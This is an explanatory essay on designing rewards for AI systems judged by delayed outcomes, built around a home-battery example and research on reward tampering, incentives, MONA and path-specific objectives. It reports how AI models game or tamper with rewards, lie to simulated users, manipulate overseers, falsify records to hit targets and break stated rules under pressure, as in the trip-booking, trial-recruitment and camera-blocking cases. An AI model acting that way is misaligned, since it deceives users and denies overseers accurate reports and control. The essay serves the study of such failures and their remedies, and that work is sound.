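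They propose three ways to find better short-term rewards. Language models could search the scientific literature for links between experimental results and long-term aims, economists and engineers could analyse what came of earlier published work, and experts could pool their judgements. All three would amount to predicting a late result from early evidence. For a home battery, such research might show which first-month measurements best predict capacity in year five, but somebody would still have to check the prediction on batteries after five years of use.

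## What a delayed reward makes worth doing

Suppose the housing company solves the problems of delay, and the AI's score depends on how many of the 1,000 batteries still hold eight kilowatt-hours in 2032. Better cells would raise that number, but so would other things, and the company should look for them before it offers the reward.

### Tracing the paths to the reward

One way to search is to draw a causal influence diagram, in which arrows connect each thing to whatever it affects. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2019) use a square for a decision by the AI, a diamond for its reward and a circle for anything else. An arrow into a square instead shows what the AI knows when it decides.

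For the battery, the square is everything the AI delivers in 2027, including the cell design, the software, the owner's manual and advice on where to install the units. The company has this path in mind:

design → performance → field record → reward

But the same delivery also opens other paths:

- advice → homes and owners → performance → field record → reward
- software → field record → reward
- manual → people who classify failures → field record → reward

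The advice can change which homes get a battery and how owners treat it. The software can overstate the battery's capacity. The manual can define misuse so broadly that staff exclude many failed batteries from the count.

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, turn such drawings into a test. An AI has a control incentive over a quantity if it could raise its reward by controlling that quantity. (They call it an instrumental control incentive, because the control is a means to the reward.) A diagram allows this incentive only if a path of arrows runs from the AI's decision, through the quantity, to the reward. More formally, an AI has a control incentive over *X* if, for every optimal way of deciding, some alternative decision *d* gives

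E[*U*(*X*_*d*)] ≠ E[*U*]

The right-hand side is the expected reward from the AI's best plan. The left-hand side is the expected reward if *X* alone took the value it would have had under *d*, while everything else followed from the best plan. For example, *X* could be the number of failures that staff attribute to misuse. The AI has a control incentive over this number if replacing it with the number that a more generous manual would have produced changes the expected reward.

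Everitt and colleagues give the example of a system that picks posts for a user and earns its reward from clicks. The posts affect clicks both directly and by changing the user's opinions, so the system has a control incentive over those opinions. An emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict, so posts that stir up strong feelings could earn the system more reward.

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) used a broader definition, in which an "intervention incentive" exists for a quantity whenever an AI could score higher if it could set that quantity at will. The battery's designer would score higher if summers were cool, so this definition covers the weather. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) criticised it for including things an agent cannot feasibly achieve. The newer test leaves out the weather because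 no arrow runs from the design to the weather. It also leaves out side effects that don't affect the reward, such as a higher price for lithium.

The company wants the AI to have a control incentive over the battery's performance, so finding a control incentive is not in itself cause for alarm. The test can rule an incentive out, but a path in the diagram shows only that an incentive is possible, and the test cannot rank incentives by strength. It also misses incentives that involve anything left out of the diagram. If nobody thinks of the regulator who sets charging limits, the diagram will have no path through the regulator, and the company will wrongly conclude that the AI has no incentive to influence the regulator.

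### Three ways to improve on 88%

To compare the incentives, the company needs numbers. Suppose that with the AI's ordinary design, 880 of the 1,000 units are healthy after five years, just short of the 90% target. The AI could improve this result in three ways (all figures are illustrative):

| What the AI does | Healthy units | Units counted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 880 | 1,000 | 88.0% |
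| Improves the chemistry | 900 | 1,000 | 90.0% |
| Steers sales to mild climates | 930 | 1,000 | 93.0% |
| Gets 60 of the 120 failures struck out as misuse | 880 | 940 | 93.6% |

If the reward rises with the percentage, the AI earns most by changing the record, although this gives no additional household a working battery. If the company pays only for reaching 90%, all three methods earn the same reward, and the AI has no reason to prefer chemistry unless it is easier. Removing 23 failures from the record would be enough to reach 90%, because 880 out of 977 is slightly over 90%.

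Changing the record also makes engineering less worthwhile. Suppose staff delete half of all failures from the record, whatever the design. With the better chemistry, 100 units fail and 50 are deleted, so the score is 900 out of 950, or 94.7%. The improvement now adds 1.1 percentage points to the score instead of two.

Everitt and Hutter distinguish reward gaming, which exploits a flaw in how people compute the reward, from reward tampering, which interferes with the computation. An AI can tamper with the program that computes the reward, with the human feedback that trains this program, or with the program's inputs. Their example of tampering with inputs is gluing a picture in front of a camera so that a task appears complete. Battery software that gives readings that are too high would also tamper with the inputs.

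Steering sales to mild climates is closer to gaming the reward. The batteries do last longer, and an audit would find that nobody had falsified the readings, but the design is no better and households in hot towns go without.

### Police departments judged on crime figures

People also change records when their superiors judge them by results. In 1994 the New York Police Department introduced Compstat, a system in which commanders answer for their area's crime figures at regular meetings. Many other American cities later adopted it. *Metrics Management and Bureaucratic Accountability* (Eckhouse, 2020) used 23 years of data to compare 47 police departments before and after they adopted Compstat or a similar system.

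Altered records are hard to detect because usually only the altered version survives. But American police can mark a reported rape as "unfounded", meaning they have concluded it did not happen, and the FBI publishes how often they do so. After departments adopted the system, the share of reported rapes marked unfounded rose by 1.9 percentage points from an average of 6.8%, an increase of more than a quarter.

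Better record-keeping could also have uncovered more false reports, so Eckhouse looked at car thefts, which people sometimes invent to defraud insurers, and at murders, which are hard to hide. The share of unfounded reports did not change meaningfully for either. The study can't completely rule out another change that coincided with adoption, but manipulation is the most plausible explanation. Marking a rape as unfounded improves the crime figures, just as excluding a failed battery improves the fleet's score.

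Departments also made at least 3,500 more arrests for minor offences per city each year, about 12% of the typical total, and serious crime did not fall.

Eckhouse models a police officer's choices to explain the pattern. A long investigation may fail, and until it succeeds, a supervisor can't tell it from idleness. If supervisors check with probability *m* and impose a penalty *z* when they see no result, an officer whose investigation succeeds with probability *p* faces an expected penalty of (1 − *p*) × *m* × *z*. An officer who makes easy arrests or edits the record faces no penalty, because these always produce a result. Even an officer who cares about solving serious crimes may therefore switch to work that looks productive.

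An AI designing a battery may face the same choice between researching a new chemistry, which may not work, and defining misuse broadly, which will reliably remove some battery failures from the count.

### Where honest advice ends

Some influence on owners is welcome. If the manual includes advice for installers to keep the battery off sun-facing walls, more batteries will last and the AI will score higher. In the diagram, this advice and steering sales both follow the same path through homes and owners, so the path test cannot distinguish help from manipulation.

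*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) gives the example of a system that warns drivers of a collision. When a good warning makes the driver brake, its prediction becomes false, which is desirable because the system is meant to prevent collisions. A news recommender that makes its readers more predictable also changes the people it serves, but it was meant to predict what they already wanted to read.

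The company could ask whether the owners would approve, but the AI may have influenced their answer. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) measure such influence against how a person's preferences would have developed without the AI. They point out that influence is sometimes the system's purpose, as in teaching or therapy. One standard they propose is that the AI's behaviour should be at least as good as having no AI, judged by every set of preferences the person might come to hold. This protects people from being talked into approval, but it can be so strict that the AI can meet it only by doing nothing.

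The advice about sunny walls would probably meet this standard. Suppose instead that the manual tells owners to run the battery only every other day. The cells wear more slowly and the score goes up, but an owner who was saving €1,200 a year now saves about €600. This defeats the purpose of buying a battery, even if some owners might be persuaded that it is sensible care. The company could usefully ask whether the advice would be worth giving if nobody were going to count the batteries in 2032.

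The same question helps with climate and misuse. It is honest to tell buyers in hot towns how long the battery will last there, even if some then decide not to buy, but exaggerating the danger to keep them out of the fleet is shaping the outcome. Staff can fairly exclude a unit that somebody drilled through, because its failure is not evidence about the design. But if the small print forbids use in any room above 25 °C, many design failures in ordinary summers will be counted as misuse.

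### Why discounting doesn't remove the incentive

An AI that gave little weight to the distant future might ignore opportunities for shaping. Reinforcement learning often includes a discount factor, like the γ that Liang and colleagues used. With a factor of 0.99 a month, a reward 60 months away keeps 0.99^60, or about 55%, of its value. With a factor of 0.95, it keeps about 5%.

But the discount factor shrinks every gain from the same late reward by the same proportion. Compared with doing nothing more, better chemistry adds 2 percentage points to the score, steering sales adds 5 and striking out failures adds 5.6. At a factor of 0.99 a month, these gains are worth about 1.1, 2.7 and 3.1 points in 2027. At 0.95, they are worth 0.09, 0.23 and 0.26. Shaping still adds more than engineering in both cases, and discounting strong enough to make shaping pointless would also remove the reason to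 build a battery that lasts.

Strong discounting can make matters worse if the AI keeps running, because it leaves the AI with little reason to design well but almost all of its reason to cheat at the end. The AI has to design better cells in 2027, but it can change the record shortly before the count. With a discount factor of 0.95 a month, striking out the failures one month before the reward is worth 5.3 points, while better chemistry is worth only 0.09 points when the AI has to choose it.

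Carroll and colleagues examined the related idea of limiting how many steps ahead an AI optimises. A shorter horizon rules out some kinds of influence because the AI has no time to carry them out. It removes the incentive for others because the loss comes within the horizon and the gain comes after it. In one of their examples, a system can turn a user into a conspiracy theorist. The user hates the first step, which loses the system 100 points, but enjoys each later one, which gains it 100. Changing the user raises the system's total score only if it looks at least three steps ahead.

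A short horizon can also leave out the later drawbacks of influencing people. Clickbait gets clicks now but erodes the user's trust over time, so only a system with a longer horizon has a reason to avoid it. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no horizon is guaranteed to remove every incentive to influence people. For the battery, a very short horizon would bring back the original problem of a design that looks good at delivery but fails in use.

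### What must hold for the incentive to matter

An incentive affects the battery only if the AI has some means of influence, such as writing the manual or talking to owners, and can foresee that using this influence will raise the reward. The AI must also either have learned in training to respond to such opportunities or want the reward.

Training can partly replace foresight, because it would favour strict manuals that scored well, even if the AI never worked out why they did. But rewards that take five years to arrive allow very few rounds of training, so an AI that shapes a five-year outcome is more likely to do so by planning ahead, perhaps with habits it learned on shorter tasks.

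Just telling a model about an incentive may do little. Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, argues that an incentive is real only if the AI's decisions depend on it. In 240 runs with two language models, Su found that motivational wording in the prompt had no detectable effect on how often the models completed tasks (*p* = 0.62), while changing the resources available to them raised success on the hardest tasks from 60% to 100%. The experiment measured ordinary task success and may have been too small to detect a slight effect, so it doesn't show that models ignore rewards.

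How an AI can exert influence depends heavily on whether it stays involved. An AI that only hands over a design can do so only through the software, manual and advice it delivers. It has to guess in 2027 which clause will exclude failures in 2031. The company can have people review everything the AI delivers, and after that the AI cannot act again.

Suppose the same AI goes on to monitor the fleet, answer owners' questions and process warranty claims. In 2030 it can see which batteries are losing capacity. It could advise those owners to replace them early, send a software update that changes the readings, or ask leading questions until an owner admits to misuse. It could do any of this without having planned it five years earlier. The company would therefore have to trace again, for every decision the AI makes, how that decision could affect its reward.

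Su's model assumes that continuity of memory and identity determines how much an AI weighs the future, and that replacing the AI reduces that weight to zero. These are not findings about real systems, but an AI that remembers the 2027 design and expects the 2032 count is clearly better placed to connect the two. Training rewards it for doing so only if the incentivized episode covers the later decisions. A separate monitoring system that earns nothing from the fleet's success has no such incentive.

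### Learners that should have ignored the future

Developers could also try to make an AI completely short-sighted, but Krueger and colleagues showed in 2020 that this is harder than it sounds. They studied learners whose behaviour changes the data they later receive. In their terms, an incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve performance. It is revealed to a learner if, with enough capacity and training, the learner would pick up the behaviour more often than chance, and hidden otherwise. A learner may still not pursue a revealed incentive, for instance because it has had too little training.

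Researchers built two very simple "unit tests" to find out when incentives become revealed. In one, a program repeatedly predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so its best guess for each is zero. But if it guesses above 0.5 for one number, the other becomes perfectly predictable in the next round. The program can accept a larger error now to make its future task easier, which the designers do not want.

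The other test adapts the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players can cooperate or defect, so that the learner plays against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more than cooperating in the current round, but it lowers the next round's reward by a full point. The learner has a discount factor of zero, so it should maximize only the current round's reward, and it passes by defecting. If it cooperates, it is giving up reward now to get more later.

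Ordinary learning algorithms passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, in which many learners train in parallel. At regular intervals, this method replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning speed. The learners then often failed, especially in large populations with frequent replacement. Each learner was still short-sighted, but selection favoured those whose earlier actions had improved their present situation.

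Selection over a longer period was only part of the explanation, because some failures occurred even when the method compared learners after every step. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated in the previous round too, so cooperation tends to appear alongside high rewards. Q-learning, a standard method that doesn't use a population of learners, could make the same mistake. In a set-up chosen to bring out this mistake, the program ended up cooperating most of the time in 10 of 30 runs.

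Krueger and colleagues tried to hide the incentive again with context swapping, which moves learners between copies of the environment. When a learner invests in the future of one copy, another learner moves in and collects the benefit. This brought the unwanted behaviour close to its original level in both tests. But with only ten learners and replacement after every step, the learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

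Context swapping failed in a more complicated simulation of a news service. Readers became more interested in the topics the system showed them, and those who liked its choices came back more often. Population-based training made the system accurate sooner, but also changed readers' interests and the mix of readers faster. After a few hundred steps, one type of reader usually dominated. Context swapping did not noticeably slow these changes. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the copies of the service had drifted apart, so that the best behaviour in one no longer suited another.

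These were tiny programs in artificial worlds, and the experimenters had built in the opportunity for influence. The results still matter for the battery because they show that the incentive depends on the whole process of training and selection. Suppose the housing company scores ten AI systems at delivery but in 2032 renews its contract only with the two whose fleets did best. The renewal rewards any system that influenced how its fleet later performed, even though that performance didn't affect the score at delivery. Swapping the systems between towns might help, but towns differ and change, as the copies of the news service did.

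### Language models that influence users or break rules

More recently, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) looked for similar behaviour in language models. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, they trained models to earn approval from simulated users. In one setting the user wanted to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that only the model could see. Users disliked hearing about the error, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. When they filtered harmful conversations out of the training data, the model stopped lying and instead discouraged users from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. An AI could similarly improve a battery's record by turning away difficult customers.

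In another setting, a user asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The simulation assumed that users who tried it would enjoy it and rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the dangers, which made users much more likely to go ahead. Williams and colleagues admit that this setting is unrealistic, but it has the same structure as an outcome reward, because the model gained by changing what people did before they gave their ratings.

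In simulated therapy conversations, the model learned to pick out susceptible users even when they made up only 2% of users. It encouraged their harmful habits but treated everyone else properly, so a check of its average behaviour could easily have missed the harm. Similarly, an AI dealing with 1,000 battery owners might need to mislead only the few whose batteries are failing.

The study offers no direct evidence that longer delays make manipulation worse. Training over up to ten steps did not produce significantly more harmful behaviour than training over one or two. Williams and colleagues attribute this result to unstable training.

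*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measures an AI's influence on real people by recording their beliefs on a scale from 0 to 100 and checking whether contact with the AI strengthens a belief or moves it across the midpoint. It separately measures whether the AI gets people to act. The housing company could use a similar scale to ask owners, before and after they talk to the AI, how much a battery's failure was their own fault.

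Other experiments give models a target and an opportunity to break the rules. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models in 40 workplace scenarios. In one, a model had to recruit at least 50 patients for a medical trial, but only 30 qualified. One model claimed without evidence that the other 25 patients' results were "data entry errors" and overwrote them with values that met the requirement. An AI might change the records of failed batteries in the same way to reach its target.

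Across all the scenarios, the rate of serious violations ranged from 0% of runs for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20, and most models committed them in at least a quarter of runs. Each scenario had one version with instructions to achieve the result and another that only described it as desirable, and violations were common in both. The models received no training reward for reaching these targets, so the violations came from dispositions they already had. The wide range shows that the same incentive can affect models very differently.

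Such behaviour is rarer when an honest method is available. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten models technical tasks with both an official procedure and a shortcut, such as taking computing credits from another team. The rules prohibited the shortcut in most versions of the tasks, allowed it in a quarter and were vague in some. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%), and two Gemini models accounted for two-thirds of these cases.

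When the official procedure was open and the shortcut forbidden, models took the shortcut in 4 of 210 runs. When the researchers blocked the official procedure, this rose to 37 of 210. Emphasising that the task was critical made no difference. Among versions that allowed the shortcut, models used it less often when it did not help with the task. These results fit the idea that models respond to what an action achieves. They also suggest that an impossible target is dangerous. If no available chemistry can last five years, the AI can reach 90% only by shaping the outcome.

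Instructions to keep working can add to the pressure. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 open models in simulated organisations where completing the task required breaking a rule. In some runs the models could stop when they chose, while in others they were told to finish the job and sent back to work up to six times if they stopped early.

Pressure to continue raised the rate at which models broke rules stated in internal documents from 32.2% to 43.6%. When the user stated the same rules directly, the rate under pressure was only 8.5%. In 98.3% of the document violations under pressure, the rule's text had appeared before the model first used a work tool, so the models had usually seen the rules they broke. These results are a reason to put a battery-monitoring AI's ban on altering readings in its direct instructions as well as in the company handbook. The models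 differed widely, however. Under pressure, GLM 5.3 broke the document rules in 1.0% of runs and gpt-oss-120b in 89.7%.

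## Changing what the reward depends on

The housing company wants to reward the AI for better cells, not for placement in homes with milder conditions, software that makes the cells look better than they are, or a manual that classes failures as misuse. It can base the reward on a forecast instead of the outcome, count only the part of the outcome that the design caused, score the AI only when nobody acts on its answer, or keep the outcome out of training.

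### Approval in place of outcomes

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed the most developed version of the first remedy in *MONA* (2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The method targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an AI earns an undeserved reward through two or more steps, none of which would earn it alone. For example, an AI might write a broad misuse clause in 2027 and use it to reject warranty claims in 2030.

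Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action at step *i* that maximises

*r*_*i* + E[γ*r*_(*i*+1) + γ²*r*_(*i*+2) + …]

where *r*_*i* is the reward for that step, E means the expected value and γ is the discount factor. Because the sum includes rewards from later steps, training can strengthen an action that earns nothing now but sets up a large reward later. Myopic optimisation keeps only *r*_*i*, which is the same as setting γ to zero.

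On its own, this would give a battery designer no reason to make anything last. MONA therefore adds an approval reward and maximises

*r*_*i* + approval_*i*

The approval for a step is the overseer's forecast of how much that step will help with the rest of the task. The AI can still learn to design for year five, but only through choices whose benefits the overseer can foresee. For the home battery, *r*_*i* could come from the acceptance tests, and the approval could come from a forecast of the battery's capacity in 2032.

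Farquhar and colleagues used the path test for control incentives to work out MONA's effect. In ordinary training, each action affects the next state of the world and, through it, all later states and rewards. The AI therefore has a control incentive over all of those states and rewards. MONA leaves later rewards out of the objective for the current action, so no path through a later state leads to anything in that objective. According to their Theorem 3.1, a MONA agent has a control incentive over the state its action immediately produces, the immediate reward and the approval, but not over any later state or reward.

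The AI would then get no extra reward when a strict misuse clause removes failures from the record in 2031. The clause would raise the reward only if the overseer read it in 2027 and thought it improved the product. But the AI can still gain by misleading the overseer, because what it delivers still affects the overseer's forecast, and the forecast affects the reward.

The theorem is about incentives and doesn't guarantee good behaviour. A short-sighted agent can still take the first step of a multi-step hack if that step happens to score well, and a model may have picked up unwanted goals elsewhere.

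### A model that writes the tests for its own code

In the first of three experiments, researchers trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google language model, on 649 programming problems written in ordinary language and evaluated it on 500 more. The model first wrote ten tests for each problem, and a separate copy of the model was asked to rate whether they were valid and correct, but not how thorough they were. The model then wrote a program and was rewarded for the share of those tests the program passed, minus a small penalty for length. The rating of the tests had a tenth of the weight of the reward for the program. Because Gemini could already solve such problems, the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer so that training had room to improve its performance.

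Some invented numbers show how the two methods can diverge. Say a set of thorough tests gets a rating of 0.9 and the program passes 60% of them, while ten copies of a trivial test get 0.7 and the program passes them all. Ordinary training adds the two steps together:

- thorough tests: 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.6 = 0.69
- trivial tests: 0.1 × 0.7 + 1.0 = 1.07

It therefore strengthens the habit of writing trivial tests. MONA compares only the first step's scores, 0.09 and 0.07, so it strengthens the habit of writing thorough tests.

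The results followed this pattern in ten runs of each method. After about 500 training steps, the ordinarily trained model typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, it tested only the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order, and submitted a program that returned its input unchanged. Both methods used the same ratings, but the model trained with MONA earned a lower measured reward and did better on high-quality tests that neither model had seen.

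The result depends on the rater, as David Lindner, one of the researchers, discussed in a 2025 interview with the AI safety podcaster Daniel Filan. Filan pointed out that trivial tests are also correct, so a rater that cared only about correctness would score them just as highly. Lindner agreed that MONA would then put no pressure on the model to avoid trivial tests, though he expected the model to write other tests out of existing habit. He thought the rater had implicitly preferred fuller tests, much as a person would find ten identical tests odd. The team did not try rewarding only correctness. MONA therefore seems to need an overseer who at least slightly prefers an honest first step to the first step of a hack, even without recognising the hack.

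### Hidden nationalities and a blocked camera

In the second experiment, the model had to summarise an invented loan application without giving the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject it using only the summary. A monitor penalised summaries that mentioned or hinted at nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while the applicant's finances predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision earned one point and a wrong one lost a point, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points.

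The ordinarily trained model scored above 0.4 while receiving almost no penalties from the monitor. In the data, the correct decision was to reject English applicants, and the model had learned to describe their finances in gloomier terms than the same finances for Welsh applicants. When the researchers switched the nationalities and changed nothing else, its score fell sharply. The model trained with MONA scored about 0.4, and switching the nationalities made little difference.

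The third experiment used a simple program that moved two boxes around a grid and earned a point for each box it pushed into a hole. The researchers wanted only one box in the hole, so a camera ended the game when it detected a box going in. Programs that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with one box and then pushed both into the hole. With MONA and accurate approval, the program pushed in only one box. MONA also removed the trick from a program that always used it at first.

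When the researchers made the approval less accurate, the program had to plan further ahead to do the task well, which made it more likely to block the camera. Poor approval can also make an AI much less useful without making it cheat. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) repeated the experiment in small pilot runs with overseers that had learned from data how to give approval. The best overseer produced no observed hacking, but the program did what the researchers intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under perfect approval.

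These experiments are good evidence that the mechanism works. But they used two-step tasks and a toy grid, so they provide little evidence of how well an overseer could forecast five years of battery use.

### When approval depends on results

An overseer might want to improve the forecast by looking at what happens next. Farquhar and colleagues tried this in the loan task by having a frozen copy of the model, which received no further training, read each summary and make the decision. They then used the score for that decision as the approval for the summary. The model in training could no longer coordinate with its own later self, but it learned that a gloomy tone made the frozen copy reject the applicant. The multi-step hack returned, and nationality influenced the decisions again.

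The housing company would make the same mistake if it based its approval on the batteries' first year in homes. The AI's manual and installation advice could then raise the approval by changing how owners used the batteries.

Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to produce an approval reward, roughly from safest to least safe. The battery versions here are illustrations:

| Basis for the approval | Battery version | What can still go wrong |
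|---|---|---|
| Whether the step would help the overseer finish the task | An engineer asks whether she could turn the design into a lasting product | She rejects good plans that she could not carry out |
| The overseer's forecast of how useful the step will be | She forecasts capacity in 2032 from the design and the reasons for it | The AI persuades her of something false |
| A forecast by a stronger predictor | Traders bet on the 2032 count | Traders expect a rigged count and bet on it |
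| A trial in which the overseer finishes the task | Her team manages a simulated fleet | The AI nudges the team into completing a hack |
| A simulation in which the AI finishes the task | The AI manages the simulated fleet | The AI exploits anything the simulator includes |
| The real outcome of the AI's work | The company counts batteries in 2032 | All the original incentives return |

They expect the second method to be the right choice in many cases and used it in their main experiments. A more accurate forecast is not always a better reward, as the betting market shows. Traders who notice that the manual will exclude many failures will correctly predict a high count, and the overseer will approve the design without knowing why the prediction is high. Simulated hindsight helped shoppers who had been misled judge a chatbot, but it carries a similar risk if the AI can influence the simulated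 outcome.

### What the overseer cannot foresee

Approval gives up the main benefit of waiting, which is that use can reveal merits and faults nobody predicted. Suppose the AI could offer three designs (the figures are illustrative):

| Design | Overseer's forecast of healthy units in 2032 | Healthy units if installed |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar cells with a clear explanation | 85% | 85% |
| A new electrolyte whose benefits are hard to see | 60% | 95% |
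| Weak cells with a persuasive report | 92% | 65% |

The approval reward is higher for the weak cells, even though an honest count in 2032 would favour the new electrolyte. Training on this reward would discourage a valuable discovery and strengthen the habit of writing persuasive reports.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the lost discovery with AlphaGo, a program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Its 37th move in their second game looked like a blunder to top players, who later recognised it as brilliant. An AI trained on expert approval would have had little chance of learning that move. In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time, since they thought developers could still detect and fix those systems' mistakes. They suggested it for cases where developers cannot tolerate even rare hidden failures and do not trust their monitors.

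A misleading report can still win approval in a single step. In the coding experiment, the model sometimes wrote a program that recognised each test and returned the expected answer, which also takes one step. The penalty for long programs discouraged this. Letting an AI explain its work may help the overseer see the value of the new electrolyte, but it also gives the AI more opportunity to mislead. Farquhar and colleagues advise developers to make each step small enough to evaluate accurately. The housing company could have different people assess the chemistry, the software and the manual, so that a persuasive chemistry report wouldn't help get a bad manual approved.

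Filan raised another objection, which he credited to the AI researcher Richard Ngo. An overseer forecasts by imagining the future, and can misjudge what they imagine. For example, an AI writing a book might open with a paragraph that makes the overseer picture a bestseller. If the overseer doesn't realise that the finished book would be propaganda for AI, their approval rewards the AI for taking the first step towards propaganda.

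Byrnes, who proposed the reward button, assesses MONA in *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"*, which uses an older name for it. He agrees that MONA solves a narrow but real problem, because training that never rewards an action for its real-world consequences cannot gradually strengthen harmful behaviour that happens to get results. He also expects MONA to train AIs to manipulate the people who audit them, through explanations that become more elaborate and eventually false wherever nobody can check them. He considers this much less dangerous than an AI manipulating auditors into helping it escape.

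His main objection is the amount of work the audit would take. An AI designing an aeroplane might propose emailing a bolt supplier to ask how hot its factory tempers the steel. Because the AI is trained only to pass the audit, the auditor must be able to pick out this email from perhaps a million similar ones as the one that helps the project, rather than just find it reasonable. That could mean redoing much of the design work.

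Requests for information are also hard to judge. In another of Byrnes's examples, an AI working on laser sensors asks to buy a $225 safety standard because it is unsure of a rule. An auditor can't tell whether the AI is really unsure, so training rewards questions that look useful over questions that would resolve the AI's own doubts. Byrnes suspects such an AI might be unable to accomplish anything significant. He also thinks it could still acquire long-term goals, because caring about the real future would often help it predict what auditors want. He bases this on his expectation that advanced AI will learn somewhat like a human brain, and warns that it may not apply to language models.

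The drawback would be greatest in the laboratory research behind a new battery, where an auditor sees one of hundreds of experiments out of context. It would be smaller for a finished design, because engineers can spend months studying it and the reasons for each choice.

### Counting only the design's effect

The company could also reward the real outcome but exclude the part that the AI achieved by influencing the surroundings. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call parts of the world "delicate" if it is hard to specify a reward for them and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing them. They give people's political beliefs as an example. For the battery, the delicate parts might be which homes are chosen and how their owners behave.

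Their method scores an action by the reward it would bring if the delicate parts of the world were as they would have been under some default action. If *a* is the AI's action, *ā* is the default and *Z* stands for the delicate parts, the score is

E[*U*(*a*, *Z*_*ā*)]

The AI's action does not affect *Z*_*ā*, so changing the delicate parts cannot raise the score. This removes the control incentive over them.

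Farquhar, Carey and Everitt demonstrate this with a simulated agent whose task is to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns 1 point and a short path earns 10, but a person is blocking the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short path. An agent trained with the new objective scores each action as though the person were still blocking the short path, so it goes the long way. If it knocks the person into the river by accident, it then takes the short path, because it can respond to changes that it had no incentive to cause.

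For the battery, suppose the company would normally sell 600 of its 1,000 units in mild towns and 400 in hot ones. The AI could raise the score by improving the cells or by steering sales to mild towns (all figures are illustrative):

| What the AI does | Units in mild towns | Healthy in mild towns | Healthy in hot towns | Ordinary score | Score with the normal 600/400 split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
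| Nothing more | 600 | 95% | 77.5% | 88% | 88% |
| Improves the chemistry | 600 | 96% | 81% | 90% | 90% |
| Steers sales to mild towns | 886 | 95% | 77.5% | 93% | 88% |

The adjusted score gives each group of towns its normal weight. Steering sales then adds nothing, while better chemistry still adds two percentage points.

### The causal knowledge this takes

To calculate the adjusted score, the company has to estimate where the batteries would have gone without the AI's influence. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt suggest three ways to do this. The company could simulate sales under a default policy it trusts, such as its old manual and sales advice. It could instead extend the usual sales trend, or fix the list of homes before the AI gives any advice.

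The company also has to know how the new battery performs in each type of home. If steering leaves only 114 units in hot towns, the estimate of 77.5% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points. The adjustment also fails if the AI changes which homes get batteries within each group. If it steers the hot-town units towards shaded walls, they will last longer, and the company will attribute the improvement to the chemistry unless it has recorded where each unit hangs.

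Experiments alone usually can't provide all of this knowledge when effects unfold over several steps. The problem arises when the same thing affects the outcome both through a path that counts and through one that doesn't. Suppose the new battery has a loud fan. The fan cools the cells, which is part of the design's effect, but it also annoys owners, who use the battery less. To separate the two effects, the company would have to observe the new battery for five years with owners who behaved as though they had the old, quiet one. It can't observe this in any real home, so it has to rely on a simulator or on assumptions about how owners behave.

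The company also has to decide which causal paths to the outcome should count toward the reward. If it holds the behaviour of owners and installers fixed, the loud fan does not lower the score, even though it makes the product worse. Honest advice to avoid sun-facing walls earns no reward either, because it works by changing what installers do. The company would have to reward good advice separately or write the manual itself.

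An AI with no incentive to influence something can still affect it by accident. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt tested their method on the simulated news service used by Krueger and colleagues, treating readers' interests as delicate. Averaged over 100 runs, those interests changed less than under ordinary training, with little loss of accuracy. Context swapping slowed the changes at first but eventually increased them. Even random recommendations changed readers' interests somewhat, because the simulated readers came to like whatever they saw. The method is safe only if the delicate parts are also "stable", meaning that unintended side effects are unlikely to do harm. For example, an AI with no incentive to influence how owners treat their batteries has no reason to mislead them, but it might still write a careless manual.

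### Fixing the definition of failure

The manual can also raise the score by changing what staff count as misuse. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies how an AI can influence the standard used to judge it. In its example, a child asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as a goal. Success as a banker is easier and earns 10 points, while success as a doctor earns 1. If the child knows that the mother will say banker and the father doctor, the child can choose the goal by choosing whom to ask.

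They call a learning process "unriggable" if the AI cannot change, on average, which standard it ends up with. An unriggable process can still be manipulated. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an AI plays white or black at chess, and the AI earns a point if its side wins. Before the toss, it can reverse the rule so that it earns a point if its side loses. The point is still equally likely to depend on a white win or a black win, but the AI can now earn it by losing on purpose, which is much easier. A battery manual could be manipulated in a similar way, by making it strict about misuse in hot homes and lenient in mild ones. It could look no stricter on average but exclude far more failures.

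Armstrong and colleagues therefore propose a stronger condition, "uninfluenceable", under which the standard depends only on facts outside the AI's control. The company could define misuse before the AI starts work and have assessors apply that definition without reading the AI's manual. This takes little effort and stops the AI from affecting its reward by influencing how failures are classified. But the company could not adapt the definition if owners later misused their batteries in ways nobody had expected.

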